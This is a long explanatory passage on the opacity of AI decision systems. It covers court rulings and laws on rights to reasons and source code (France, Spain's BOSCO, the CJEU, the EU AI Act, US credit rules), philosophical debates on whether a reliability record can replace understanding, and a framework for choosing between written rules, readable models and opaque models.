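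Both kinds of rule are hard to enforce. Good AI-written code looks much like human-written code, so a ban depends largely on contributors' honesty. A reviewer can test a contributor's understanding by asking why a particular line is there, but the contributor can pass the question to the same AI and paste in its reply. That reply may sound plausible but be wrong, like a chatbot's account of why it refused Marta. With code, though, the reviewer can check the reply against the line itself.

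## Decisions for which the law demands reasons or source code

The law often entitles people to information about decisions that affect them, so a benefits office or a bank has less choice than an open-source project, which can decide whether contributors must understand their code. Depending on where she lived, Marta might be able to demand the discount office's source code, its reasons for refusing her, or general information about how the program makes decisions.

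| Demand | What the office would hand over | Can an opaque model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The six rules, or a network's weights and the code that runs it | Yes, but nobody can compare the weights with the law |
| Reasons for one decision | "Your income is 17,000 euros and your limit is 16,750" | Only with an after-the-fact explanation, which may be wrong |
| General information about the logic | A leaflet on which facts count and roughly how | Yes, if a rough description is enough |

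### A French limit on self-learning algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data protection law that let public authorities decide individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks whether new laws comply with the constitution. They argued that because a "self-learning" algorithm can revise the rules it applies, the authority wouldn't know which rules had produced a decision and couldn't publish them in advance, as it has to with regulations.

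In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel upheld this part of the law because it came with safeguards:

- The algorithm may apply only rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance.
- The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, if the person asks, describe its main features. If it can't do this without revealing a protected secret, the algorithm may not decide alone.
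- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider the case without relying on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin.

The judges added that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. They therefore concluded that an authority can't rely solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

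If the discount office trained a large network on its old files and then never changed the weights, the ban on self-revision wouldn't apply. Even a network that the office retrained every month might be allowed if an official approved each new version. The decision doesn't specify what approval involves, so an official might look only at the test scores.

The other requirements are harder to meet. The office fixed the weights before Marta applied, but no official defined a rule about pensions. A lawyer could reply that the office defined the rules by adopting the model, but the office would still have to give an explanation that is both detailed and intelligible. A list of every multiplication would be unintelligible, and "your income was too high" would lack detail. An after-the-fact explanation could meet both requirements and still be wrong. An opaque network would therefore probably fail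 even if it never changed, whereas the four-number scorer would pass, because the office can show Marta the whole calculation. This is an inference from the judges' wording, since they were not assessing a particular model.

These limits apply only when an algorithm decides alone. The office could try to avoid them by having a clerk sign every refusal and saying that a person made the decision, even if the clerk handles 200 forms in an eight-hour day and so has less than two and a half minutes for each. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

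### BOSCO and the fight for its code

In Spain, a dispute over an electricity discount led to a demand for the source code of BOSCO, the program that checks whether applicants qualify. The ministry responsible for energy introduced it in November 2017. An electricity supplier enters the details of an applicant and their household, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag, which the supplier has to follow. According to *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) of the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's Supreme Court, BOSCO gives a reason when it can't complete the check, but not when an applicant fails it.

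*The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by the European free-software charity FSFE, reports that 2.4 million people had the discount under the earlier scheme. All of them had to reapply by the end of 2018, and close to 1.5 million people were then approved, although an estimated 4.5 million met the conditions. These figures don't prove that the program was at fault, since the rules had become stricter and many eligible people may never have applied.

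Individual cases were better evidence. Rejected applicants contacted Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid that monitors public institutions. According to FSFE, one was a widowed pensioner who was entitled to the discount regardless of her income, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also told the court that the program required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations didn't mention.

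Civio asked for the code in 2018, and the ministry didn't reply. In February 2019 Spain's Transparency Council, which handles complaints about access to public information, ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and the test results, but refused access to the code on intellectual property grounds. Civio made the errors public that year, according to its case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. It had therefore found them without the code, but it couldn't tell whether there were others.

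Civio then went to court and lost, first in December 2021 and again at the National Court in April 2024. The ministry's technical expert had argued that an attacker could study the code, find a flaw that nobody else knew about, and use it undetected to reach data on people's incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the government also warned that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

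The National Court also accepted the government lawyer's argument that BOSCO is only a tool, so nobody needs to see the program. The law governs the decision it produces, he said, and anyone who thinks that decision is unlawful can challenge it.

### What the Supreme Court decided

On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned these rulings and ordered the ministry to give Civio the source code. In response to the lawyer's argument, it said that people who don't know why BOSCO refused them are in a poor position to complain. Because the program is automatic, a single mistake also affects every similar applicant. Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked correctly.

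The judges accepted that copyright protects BOSCO's code, which Civio had conceded at the hearing. But they reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, which matters much less when a public authority makes a program for a public task and doesn't compete in a market. The ministry could limit any remaining risk by forbidding Civio to pass on the code or by requiring confidentiality.

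The judges accepted the experts' finding that revealing source code makes a program's security weaknesses more serious. But the experts had said this about every program, so if it justified a refusal, nobody could ever obtain a public body's source code. The law on access to information also requires a court to weigh the risk in each case. The code itself contained no personal data. The judges added that the government had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, and that outside readers can find flaws for the authority to fix.

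That last benefit is smaller if only one organisation may read the code and must keep it confidential. But confidentiality also keeps the code from attackers, which matters more now that AI models can search programs for flaws cheaply.

The ministry had explained in general terms what BOSCO does. The judges found this insufficient because only the code would allow an exact check of whether the program's instructions followed the regulations. Their reasoning fits ordinary software, in which a bug can make a program depart from its specification. Someone who has only the specification can find mistakes in the plan but may miss mistakes in the program.

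The ruling gives Civio access to the code but doesn't order the ministry to publish it for everyone, and it doesn't make all public software open. The judges held that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, especially when a program decides on social rights.

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its report on that year, which listed enforcing the ruling among its goals for 2026. In August, Vink (2026) reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests to challenge administrations that refused to comply with the ruling, including over algorithms in social security and employment services. Neither Vink nor Civio's case page mentions the ministry handing over BOSCO's code.

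### Why the same order would do less for a network

BOSCO is rule-based, and it was opaque to Civio because its code was secret. A reader with the code could look for the rule on widowed pensioners and compare it with the regulation. The judges described the code as an attempt to translate the legal conditions into a computer language.

If the ministry had instead trained a large network on old decisions, the same order would have given Civio a file of weights. Civio could have run the network on thousands of invented applications, and would probably have discovered that it refused widowed pensioners who were entitled to the discount. That would have been progress, but Civio couldn't have read the weights to check whether the network followed every other condition in the regulations. The court granted access to allow that check.

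An authority can therefore comply with a demand to disclose an opaque model without achieving the purpose of disclosure. If decisions about social rights must be checked exactly against the law, a court could reasonably ask whether an authority may use a model that makes such checking impossible. The Spanish judges didn't have to answer that question, because nobody disputed that BOSCO's code could be read.

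### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person subject to a fully automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This differs from a right to source code, which most people who want an explanation have no use for. The EU's Court of Justice had to decide what the phrase means in a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

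A phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty even though it had told her nothing further.

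The customer went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert listed four things:

1. the personal data that the agency had used;
2. the formula that produced her score;
3. the value that she got for each factor;
4. the ranges within which different data get the same value, such as an age bracket.

The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

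With the first three items, the customer could have recalculated her score, as Marta can with the four-number scorer. The Court of Justice chose a different standard in February 2025. The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). The explanation must let them understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The judges held that handing over a complicated formula wouldn't achieve this, but suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

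A counterfactual explanation, which describes how different data would have changed the decision, can be given even for an opaque model. It is harder to describe the principles a network applied, since its developers may not know them. The GDPR will not be a great obstacle to opaque models if national courts accept counterfactual explanations as sufficient, but it may be if they insist on the principles.

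The Court's standard is easier for an ordinary person to use than the expert's, but harder to check. Marta can understand "with an income of 16,700 euros you would have got the discount", but she has to trust that the office really ran the test. A formula would let her nephew check the calculation. The Tribunal Supremo noted in the BOSCO case that the GDPR's duty to explain differs from a duty to provide source code, but does not rule out access to the code.

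Companies often respond to requests for an explanation by saying that their method is a trade secret. The Court of Justice has ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. An expert may then be able to examine the formula without the customer seeing it.

### The AI Act

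The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess whether people qualify for public benefits, and most credit-scoring systems. Under Article 13, a developer must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. This helps the discount office but does not directly help Marta.

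Article 86 is meant for people in her position. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the French limits, this right also covers cases where a human made the final decision with the system's help.

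The office could explain the system's role without examining the network's inner workings. It might write that the network gave Marta a probability of 0.475 and that a clerk refused the discount because this was below 0.5. The office must also explain the decision's "main elements", which the Act doesn't define. If these are the facts that mattered most, the office would again need an after-the-fact explanation.

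The six rules would probably be exempt from all these duties, because the Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. BOSCO is probably exempt for the same reason, so anyone harmed by a future error in BOSCO would have to rely on the GDPR and Spanish law. The exclusion is understandable in a law about AI, but the widowed pensioner's case shows that people can need an explanation of a rule-based program just as much as one of an AI system.

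The Act's duties start at different times:

- Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data.
- Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious.
- The high-risk duties, including Article 13, were also due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

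Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the negotiators also agreed to postpone the rules that define them. The right to an explanation will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons. The lender can state them in the refusal notice or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

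Under the official commentary on the regulation, lenders that use a score can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it as the reasons. For a weighted sum like the discount office's scorer, this method gives the same figures as SHAP, so Marta's notice would list her income first and her household size second. Lenders with opaque models can therefore use SHAP to produce a similar list, but the list will also have SHAP's problems.

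The reasons have to be true, but they don't have to explain much. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time. If the age of the applicant's car counted, the lender must give it as a reason, even when the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan, but doesn't have to justify the connection. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

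An opaque model can easily produce a list in this form, but the lender also has to know that the list is accurate. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues Regulation B, stated that lenders can't excuse themselves by saying that their model is too complicated to explain. The Bureau can withdraw that statement because it was guidance, but the duty to give reasons is in the Act, so only Congress can abolish it. The revision of Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

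The American rule is narrower than the European ones because it covers credit but not benefits. But it is more precise about what a refusal notice must contain, and the applicant doesn't have to show that a computer made the decision.

### Why people might have a right to reasons

These laws differ so much partly because lawmakers wrote them for different purposes. *The Right to Explanation*, an article by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, makes a moral argument that could support most of them. People depend heavily on institutions they can't easily avoid, such as employers, schools and benefits offices. To look after their own interests, they need to be able to plan ahead based on an institution's rules and hold it to account when it gets something wrong. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy, and argues that people can't do either part of it properly without explanations.

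Marta's case shows both uses. Suppose a neighbour offers her work that would bring in another 900 euros a year. Under the six rules she can accept and keep her discount, because her income of 17,900 euros would still be below her limit of 18,000. With another 1,100 euros she would lose the discount. If the office later refuses her by mistake, she can point to the line it misapplied.

One objection to requiring reasons is that people care about getting the right result, not about knowing how an office reached it. If the decisions are fair and there is a good appeal, reasons might add little. Giving them may also force the office to use a less accurate model or help applicants exploit the rules. Someone might sensibly prefer an office that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases without giving reasons to one that makes 300 but explains its decisions.

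The strength of this objection depends on how the appeal works. Suppose the first office refuses 4,000 applicants, and its 100 mistakes are all wrongful refusals. An applicant who gets no reasons knows only that the chance of a mistake is one in 40, so most of the 100 will probably not appeal. The second office wrongly refuses 300 people, but someone whose letter lists the wrong income or leaves out their pension can see the mistake. If two thirds of the 300 appeal and win, the second office is left with 100 uncorrected mistakes, about as many as the first.

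The first office could avoid this problem by having a clerk reconsider every refusal from scratch, which would take one clerk about nine months at 20 minutes each. If the clerk didn't repeat the program's mistakes, the 100 people would get the discount without learning why the program had refused them. A thorough review of every refusal may correct errors better than an explanation that most people will never read. BOSCO had no such review, so its applicants had to start a complaint themselves without knowing what to complain about.

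Even a good appeals process doesn't help Marta decide whether to take the neighbour's work, because she can appeal only after a refusal. The office could solve this without explaining its model, even if the model is an opaque network. It could put a simulator online, where she could enter an income of 17,900 euros and see the result, and promise to keep the model unchanged for a year.

It might also help her contest a refusal. She could test how much her pension raises her limit, and if the law entitles pensioners to more, she has grounds for a complaint without needing the model's weights. But this works only because there is a written rule to compare the result with. A bank may never have stated how much an applicant's income or the age of their car should count. A customer can use the bank's simulator to find out what would change the decision, but not whether the bank is treating them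 as it should.

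## Whether a record of reliability can replace understanding

A customer who can't tell whether a bank is treating them properly might still accept its decision if the bank's model is rarely wrong. People rely on many things they don't understand because those things have worked before. Several philosophers argue that a good record can justify relying on opaque models too, and that insisting on explanations can do harm.

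### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can be right to use a treatment nobody can explain, because careful testing can show that it helps. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works. They have used lithium to steady people's moods for half a century, and the reason it works is still uncertain.

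Explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They got cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

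London concludes that accuracy should come first, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Suppose an opaque model misses 50 tumours in 1,000 and a readable one misses 80. A hospital that insists on the readable model will miss more tumours unless reading the model helps its doctors catch at least 30 more.

London argues that hospitals should use a model only for the exact task on which testers have shown it to be accurate, and only after trials that compare it with ordinary care and measure what happens to patients. On this view, the network in the asthma case correctly predicted who dies under existing care, but using it to decide who needs care would have been a mistake.

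*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer readable systems to more accurate opaque ones. That preference is a weak reason to choose a readable system if patients die because of it, but a stronger one if doctors would ignore advice they can't understand. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque models that act without a doctor, but not against every unexplained medical tool.

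### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a more general version of the argument. They write about computer simulations, which perform far too many steps for a person to check. They start from reliabilism, the view that people have good reason for a belief if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated this view with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

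Plain reliabilism doesn't require anyone to show that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek add this requirement for simulations and list four kinds of evidence:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- agreement between models that researchers built in different ways;
- a history of successes and failures;
- expert judgement, which they consider rather weak on its own.

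Their example of the second kind compares two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual Italians, using detailed data on the population. The other divided the map into small cells and modelled travel between them. If such different models give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from a peculiarity of either one.

Only some of this carries over to trained models. A network that decides on discounts has no equations to solve, so nobody can check whether it solves them correctly. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence, because they may have learned the same mistake from similar data. The remaining evidence is comparison with the facts and a history of results.

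A record of reliability can be enough to justify believing an AI system's results without understanding how it produced them. Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a network that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data show that a high share of the predictions are very accurate, so a biologist has good grounds for believing the next one. Peters (2024) adds in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists who work without AI also draw conclusions that may turn out to be wrong. Demanding full transparency from AI before believing its results may therefore be asking too much.

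### A double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics ask more of machines than of people. A judge who explains a sentence gives reasons, not an account of what happened in the judge's brain, and may not know the real cause of the decision. A loan officer may favour an applicant for being well dressed and sincerely give another reason. In an experiment from the 1970s, people were more willing to let a stranger push in at a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even when the reason was only that the stranger had to make copies.

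Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines should have to give the same sort of reasons as people, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. They also argue that how much transparency to demand should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill states the double standard argument as two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.

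The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have two replies. The first starts from the principle, which Zerilli and colleagues accept, that decisions should be as transparent as possible at a reasonable cost. Engineers can often inspect a program's design more easily than anyone can inspect a brain. They can also change the design, so they are responsible for it in a way that nobody is responsible for how another person's brain works.

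A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. An explanation in terms of reasons would be that the software pushed the nose down because it registered the nose as too high. But to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor and that this sensor had failed.

Their second reply is that there are no ordinary reasons behind some networks' outputs. They imagine a network that recognises dogs partly by multiplying the seventh power of one pixel's value by the cube root of another's. Nobody can put this into words as a reason for seeing a dog, and a simpler explanation may not accurately describe what the network does.

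The first reply is stronger. Even if a network and a clerk were equally opaque today, it would make sense to hold the network to a higher standard if engineers could make it more transparent without much difficulty. The second supports less than Günther and Kasirzadeh claim. They say that people must fall back on explanations of the network's design, but engineers can know every detail of that design and still not know why the network identified a dog in an image. The network's lack of reasons is a better argument for testing it more rigorously, or for not using it, than for relying on explanations of its design.

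A single network also makes the same mistake in every similar case, whereas twenty clerks make different mistakes, and an applicant who appeals may get a more careful clerk. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's ruling also affects everyone in a similar position. But supreme courts usually publish their reasoning, so lawyers can find the flaw in it and argue for a different result next time.

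### How many tests it takes

All these arguments for trusting a record depend on someone having shown that the system is reliable. Suppose the discount office runs its network on n applications with known correct answers, and the network gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The office can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is the one for which

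(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the office can say that the failure rate is probably no higher than 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the office needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. Someone also has to work out the right answer for each trial. At ten minutes per application, three million would take a clerk nearly 300 years of full-time work.

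Medicine faces the same limit. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in a trial and none of them has liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Among a million patients, that would be 1,000 cases. This is one reason regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approving a drug. London likewise wants hospitals to keep checking a model's accuracy while they use it.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future cases. A million tests on couples would reveal little about families of seven. The result applies only to the version the office tested. If the office retrains the network, the old trials are still encouraging, but they no longer support the same bound.

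### Why flight software needs more than tests

For large passenger aircraft, regulators want any single failure that would cause a catastrophe to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years, and a change to the software would strictly mean starting again.

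Aviation authorities therefore also examine how developers produced the software. The main standard, DO-178C, requires developers to link every requirement to the code that implements it. For more critical software, they must also trace the code back to its requirements. If a line of code has no requirement, either someone forgot to write one or the program does something nobody asked for. Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests didn't reach. For the most critical software, they must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

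None of this proves that the failure rate is below one in a billion, but it gives grounds for more confidence than any practical amount of testing could. It also can't correct a bad requirement. The software in the 737 MAX was rule-based code, and the fatal weakness was in what its designers had decided it should do with the signal from one sensor.

A trained component doesn't fit this scheme. Developers can trace the code that runs a network for recognising runways in camera images, but they can't point to the weights that meet the requirement to ignore a nearby motorway.

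The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed a way to deal with this in November 2025, after several years of work on guidance. Much of the scrutiny would move from the code to the data and the training. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that their data cover them. They would also have to document the training, test the network on new and unusual inputs, and monitor it in service. The agency is starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaving more autonomous ones for later.

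Setting requirements for an AI system's training data is a sensible substitute for inspecting code, but it gives a weaker kind of assurance. Requiring the training images to include fog makes mistakes in fog less likely. It doesn't let anyone check what the network will do in fog, as they could by reading a line of code.

### What Waymo's record covers

Driverless taxis have one of the largest safety records of any system that relies on an opaque model. By the end of June 2026, cars run by the American company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes over the whole distance instead of more than 1,000.

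The human figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. Waymo lists the institute among its research partners, so the study isn't fully independent. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, by journalists at Understanding AI, examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars were at fault, it was almost always because they were too cautious.

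Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, and nobody had to understand the cars' networks to measure them. The figures show that replacing the average driver with a Waymo car has prevented injuries on these streets. The cars may still be no safer than a careful, sober person, because the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles people drive. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a death would only just rule out a rate that high.

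The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways. If one of its cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, this wouldn't contradict the 82%, which excludes freeways. But someone who had relied on the city record to predict how the cars would behave on freeways would have had no warning. Even on a city street, the mistake wouldn't count in the crash statistics if nobody crashed.

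Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions. If the newest version handled some situation worse than earlier ones, the older miles would help to hide the decline. The company therefore evaluates each version separately before release, using simulations and other methods, and treats the crash figures as a later check on that process.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

Chatbots can be right nearly all the time and still fail on questions that look trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of easy tasks, each with four closely related versions. One task is to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that aren't steaming. Each model answered every version six times.

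The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers used the six answers to estimate how often a model would get a whole group right, meaning four correct answers to each of the four versions. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt.

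Clustering matters because the rule of three assumes independent trials. If a model always counts the mugs in one picture correctly, asking it 1,000 times produces 1,000 correct answers but evidence about only one picture. It may always miscount the mugs in the next. A tester who wants to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 different questions, representative of those users will ask.

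Different models can also share a weakness. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, but few failed on the other three. The models came from three companies, so agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between Durán and Formanek's two epidemic simulations.

The percentages don't show how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three people in four could solve. The best models scored above 91% on a single try.

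People and models fail on different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest tasks. A clerk who supervises a chatbot therefore can't predict its mistakes by judging which cases seem difficult, and a good record on hard cases is not much evidence that it will handle easy ones.

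### When a record is enough

A track record can replace understanding if four conditions hold. The system must have handled many cases like the next one. People must find out quickly whether its outputs were right. They must be able to correct its mistakes, since no realistic amount of testing can rule them out. Finally, circumstances must stay much as they were when the record was built.

A spam filter nearly meets these conditions. It sorts millions of similar messages, users soon notice most of its mistakes, and they can usually recover a lost message from the junk folder. Spammers change their methods, but quick feedback lets the developers see this and retrain the filter. An aircraft's flight controls don't meet the third condition, so their developers need other kinds of evidence. Waymo's cars meet the conditions fairly well for minor crashes on city streets, but a death can't be undone,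 and freeways may be too different from the streets where the crash figures come from.

The discount office has plenty of similar cases and can pay back money it wrongly withheld, but its feedback is poor. Some people it wrongly refuses will never complain, and people who wrongly get the discount have no reason to, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the network works. The office could have clerks decide 300 randomly chosen cases a year without seeing the network's answers, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. If the clerks were right and never disagreed with the network, its error rate would probably be below 1%. Checking is harder for a bank, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway.

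A record of reliability can also become outdated when the office's circumstances change. If parliament raises the pension allowance in January, the network's record shows only how well it applied the old law. The network needs retraining and then a new record. With the six rules, a programmer changes one number, and a reader can check the new line the same day.

A good record also does little to help someone contest a particular decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct serves people better than transparency about the algorithm. Even a very low error rate doesn't show whether the office was wrong in Marta's case. Where the law entitles her to reasons, the office still has to give them.

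## Choosing between rules, readable models and opaque models

A good track record can be enough for a spam filter, but not for an office that has to give Marta reasons. The kind of system that suits a task depends on a few facts about it. It helps to establish these in order, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

### Five questions in order

| Question | Answer | What the answer rules out |
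|---|---|---|
| 1. Can people write down the correct rule? | Yes | A trained model as the decision-maker |
| | No | Written rules on their own |
| 2. Does anyone have a right to the rule or to reasons? | To the rule | Any opaque model |
| | To reasons | An opaque model that decides alone |
| 3. Can someone check each output without knowing how the system produced it? | Yes | Rejecting a model only because it is opaque |
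| | No | Relying on a checker |
| 4. Are errors rare, visible and reversible? | Yes | Insisting on understanding for safety's sake |
| | No | Relying on a good record alone |
| 5. How much accuracy would a readable model lose? | Little | An opaque model, unless mistakes hardly matter |
| | A lot | A readable model, unless reasons matter more than the lost accuracy |

The first question is whether rules define the right answer. The law defines who gets the electricity discount, so a network that agreed with the law in 99.9% of cases would be wrong about 1,000 applicants in every million. A bank's rule for who will repay a loan only makes a prediction, and later events show whether the rule was any good. In some tasks, rules define only part of the answer. If a benefit depends on whether two people "live as a couple", an official may have to judge that fact, and written rules can decide the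 rest.

Rights come before accuracy because the office can't give up Marta's right to reasons on her behalf. The third question matters when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633 without knowing how a program found the factors. The fifth question comes last because it takes the most work to answer. Someone has to build a good readable model and a good opaque one and compare them.

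### Six decisions

For benefit eligibility, the first question is enough. The office should use written rules, and an official should supply any fact that takes judgement. An opaque model could still help to find people who qualify but never applied, because a wrong guess would only mean sending an unnecessary letter. Someone who cares more about speed than about reasons might also let a neural network approve some applications and use the rules to decide the rest. No applicant would be worse off, but taxpayers would pay for the wrongful approvals.

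In credit scoring, nobody can write rules that determine who will repay. A readable model is the better default, even if it is slightly less accurate, because applicants often have a legal right to reasons and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lost accuracy can still deny people loans they would have repaid. Suppose a bank could safely lend to 60,000 of its 100,000 applicants with a readable model and to 61,000 with an opaque one. The opaque model would give 1,000 more people a loan, but the 39,000 it refused would get no reliable reasons, so the choice depends on whether accuracy or the right to reasons matters more.

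Nobody can describe a tumour in terms of pixels, and readable models do much worse on images. A biopsy can confirm or rule out a tumour that the model reports, but doctors don't take biopsies from patients whose scans look clear, and a missed tumour can do irreversible harm before anyone finds it. The best choice is probably an opaque model that can raise suspicions the doctor didn't have but can't overrule the doctor's own, once trials have shown that patients do better with it. If the doctor and the model each missed 10% of tumours and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. The real figure would be higher, since faint tumours are hard for both. Some patients would also have needless biopsies. Someone who shares London's view that accuracy comes first would let the model read scans alone if trials showed that this saved more lives, while someone who wants a doctor to answer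 for every diagnosis would still want a doctor to read them.

Spam filtering suits an opaque model because spammers would soon get around a fixed list of rules, and users can recover a lost message from the junk folder. An opaque model is no longer suitable if the mail provider deletes suspected spam outright, because users then can't see or undo the filter's mistakes. A small firm whose invoices keep landing in junk folders might also want to know why. It has some grounds for asking, because a provider with hundreds of millions of users has a lot of power over it.

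Flight control calls for written code, with proofs of its most important properties where engineers can manage them. Engineers can specify how an aircraft's controls should respond to its speed, its angle and the pilot's commands. A crash can't be undone, and no practical amount of testing can show that crashes are rare enough. A neural network might do better in an emergency that the programmers never considered, such as serious damage to a wing. Someone who gives more weight to such emergencies might want a network on board, but they are so rare that it would be hard to show that the network prevents more crashes than it causes.

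No readable model can do the job of a general chat assistant, so the choice is between an opaque model and no assistant. Its developers and users can still choose which jobs to give it. If Marta asks about her discount, the assistant should run the office's six rules and report the result instead of working out its own answer. People can check a recipe by tasting the soup and code by running it, but they can't easily check advice that a chest pain is harmless. Cautious people would keep assistants away from medical questions, while others would reply that many users have no doctor to ask.

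### Rules that an AI drafts

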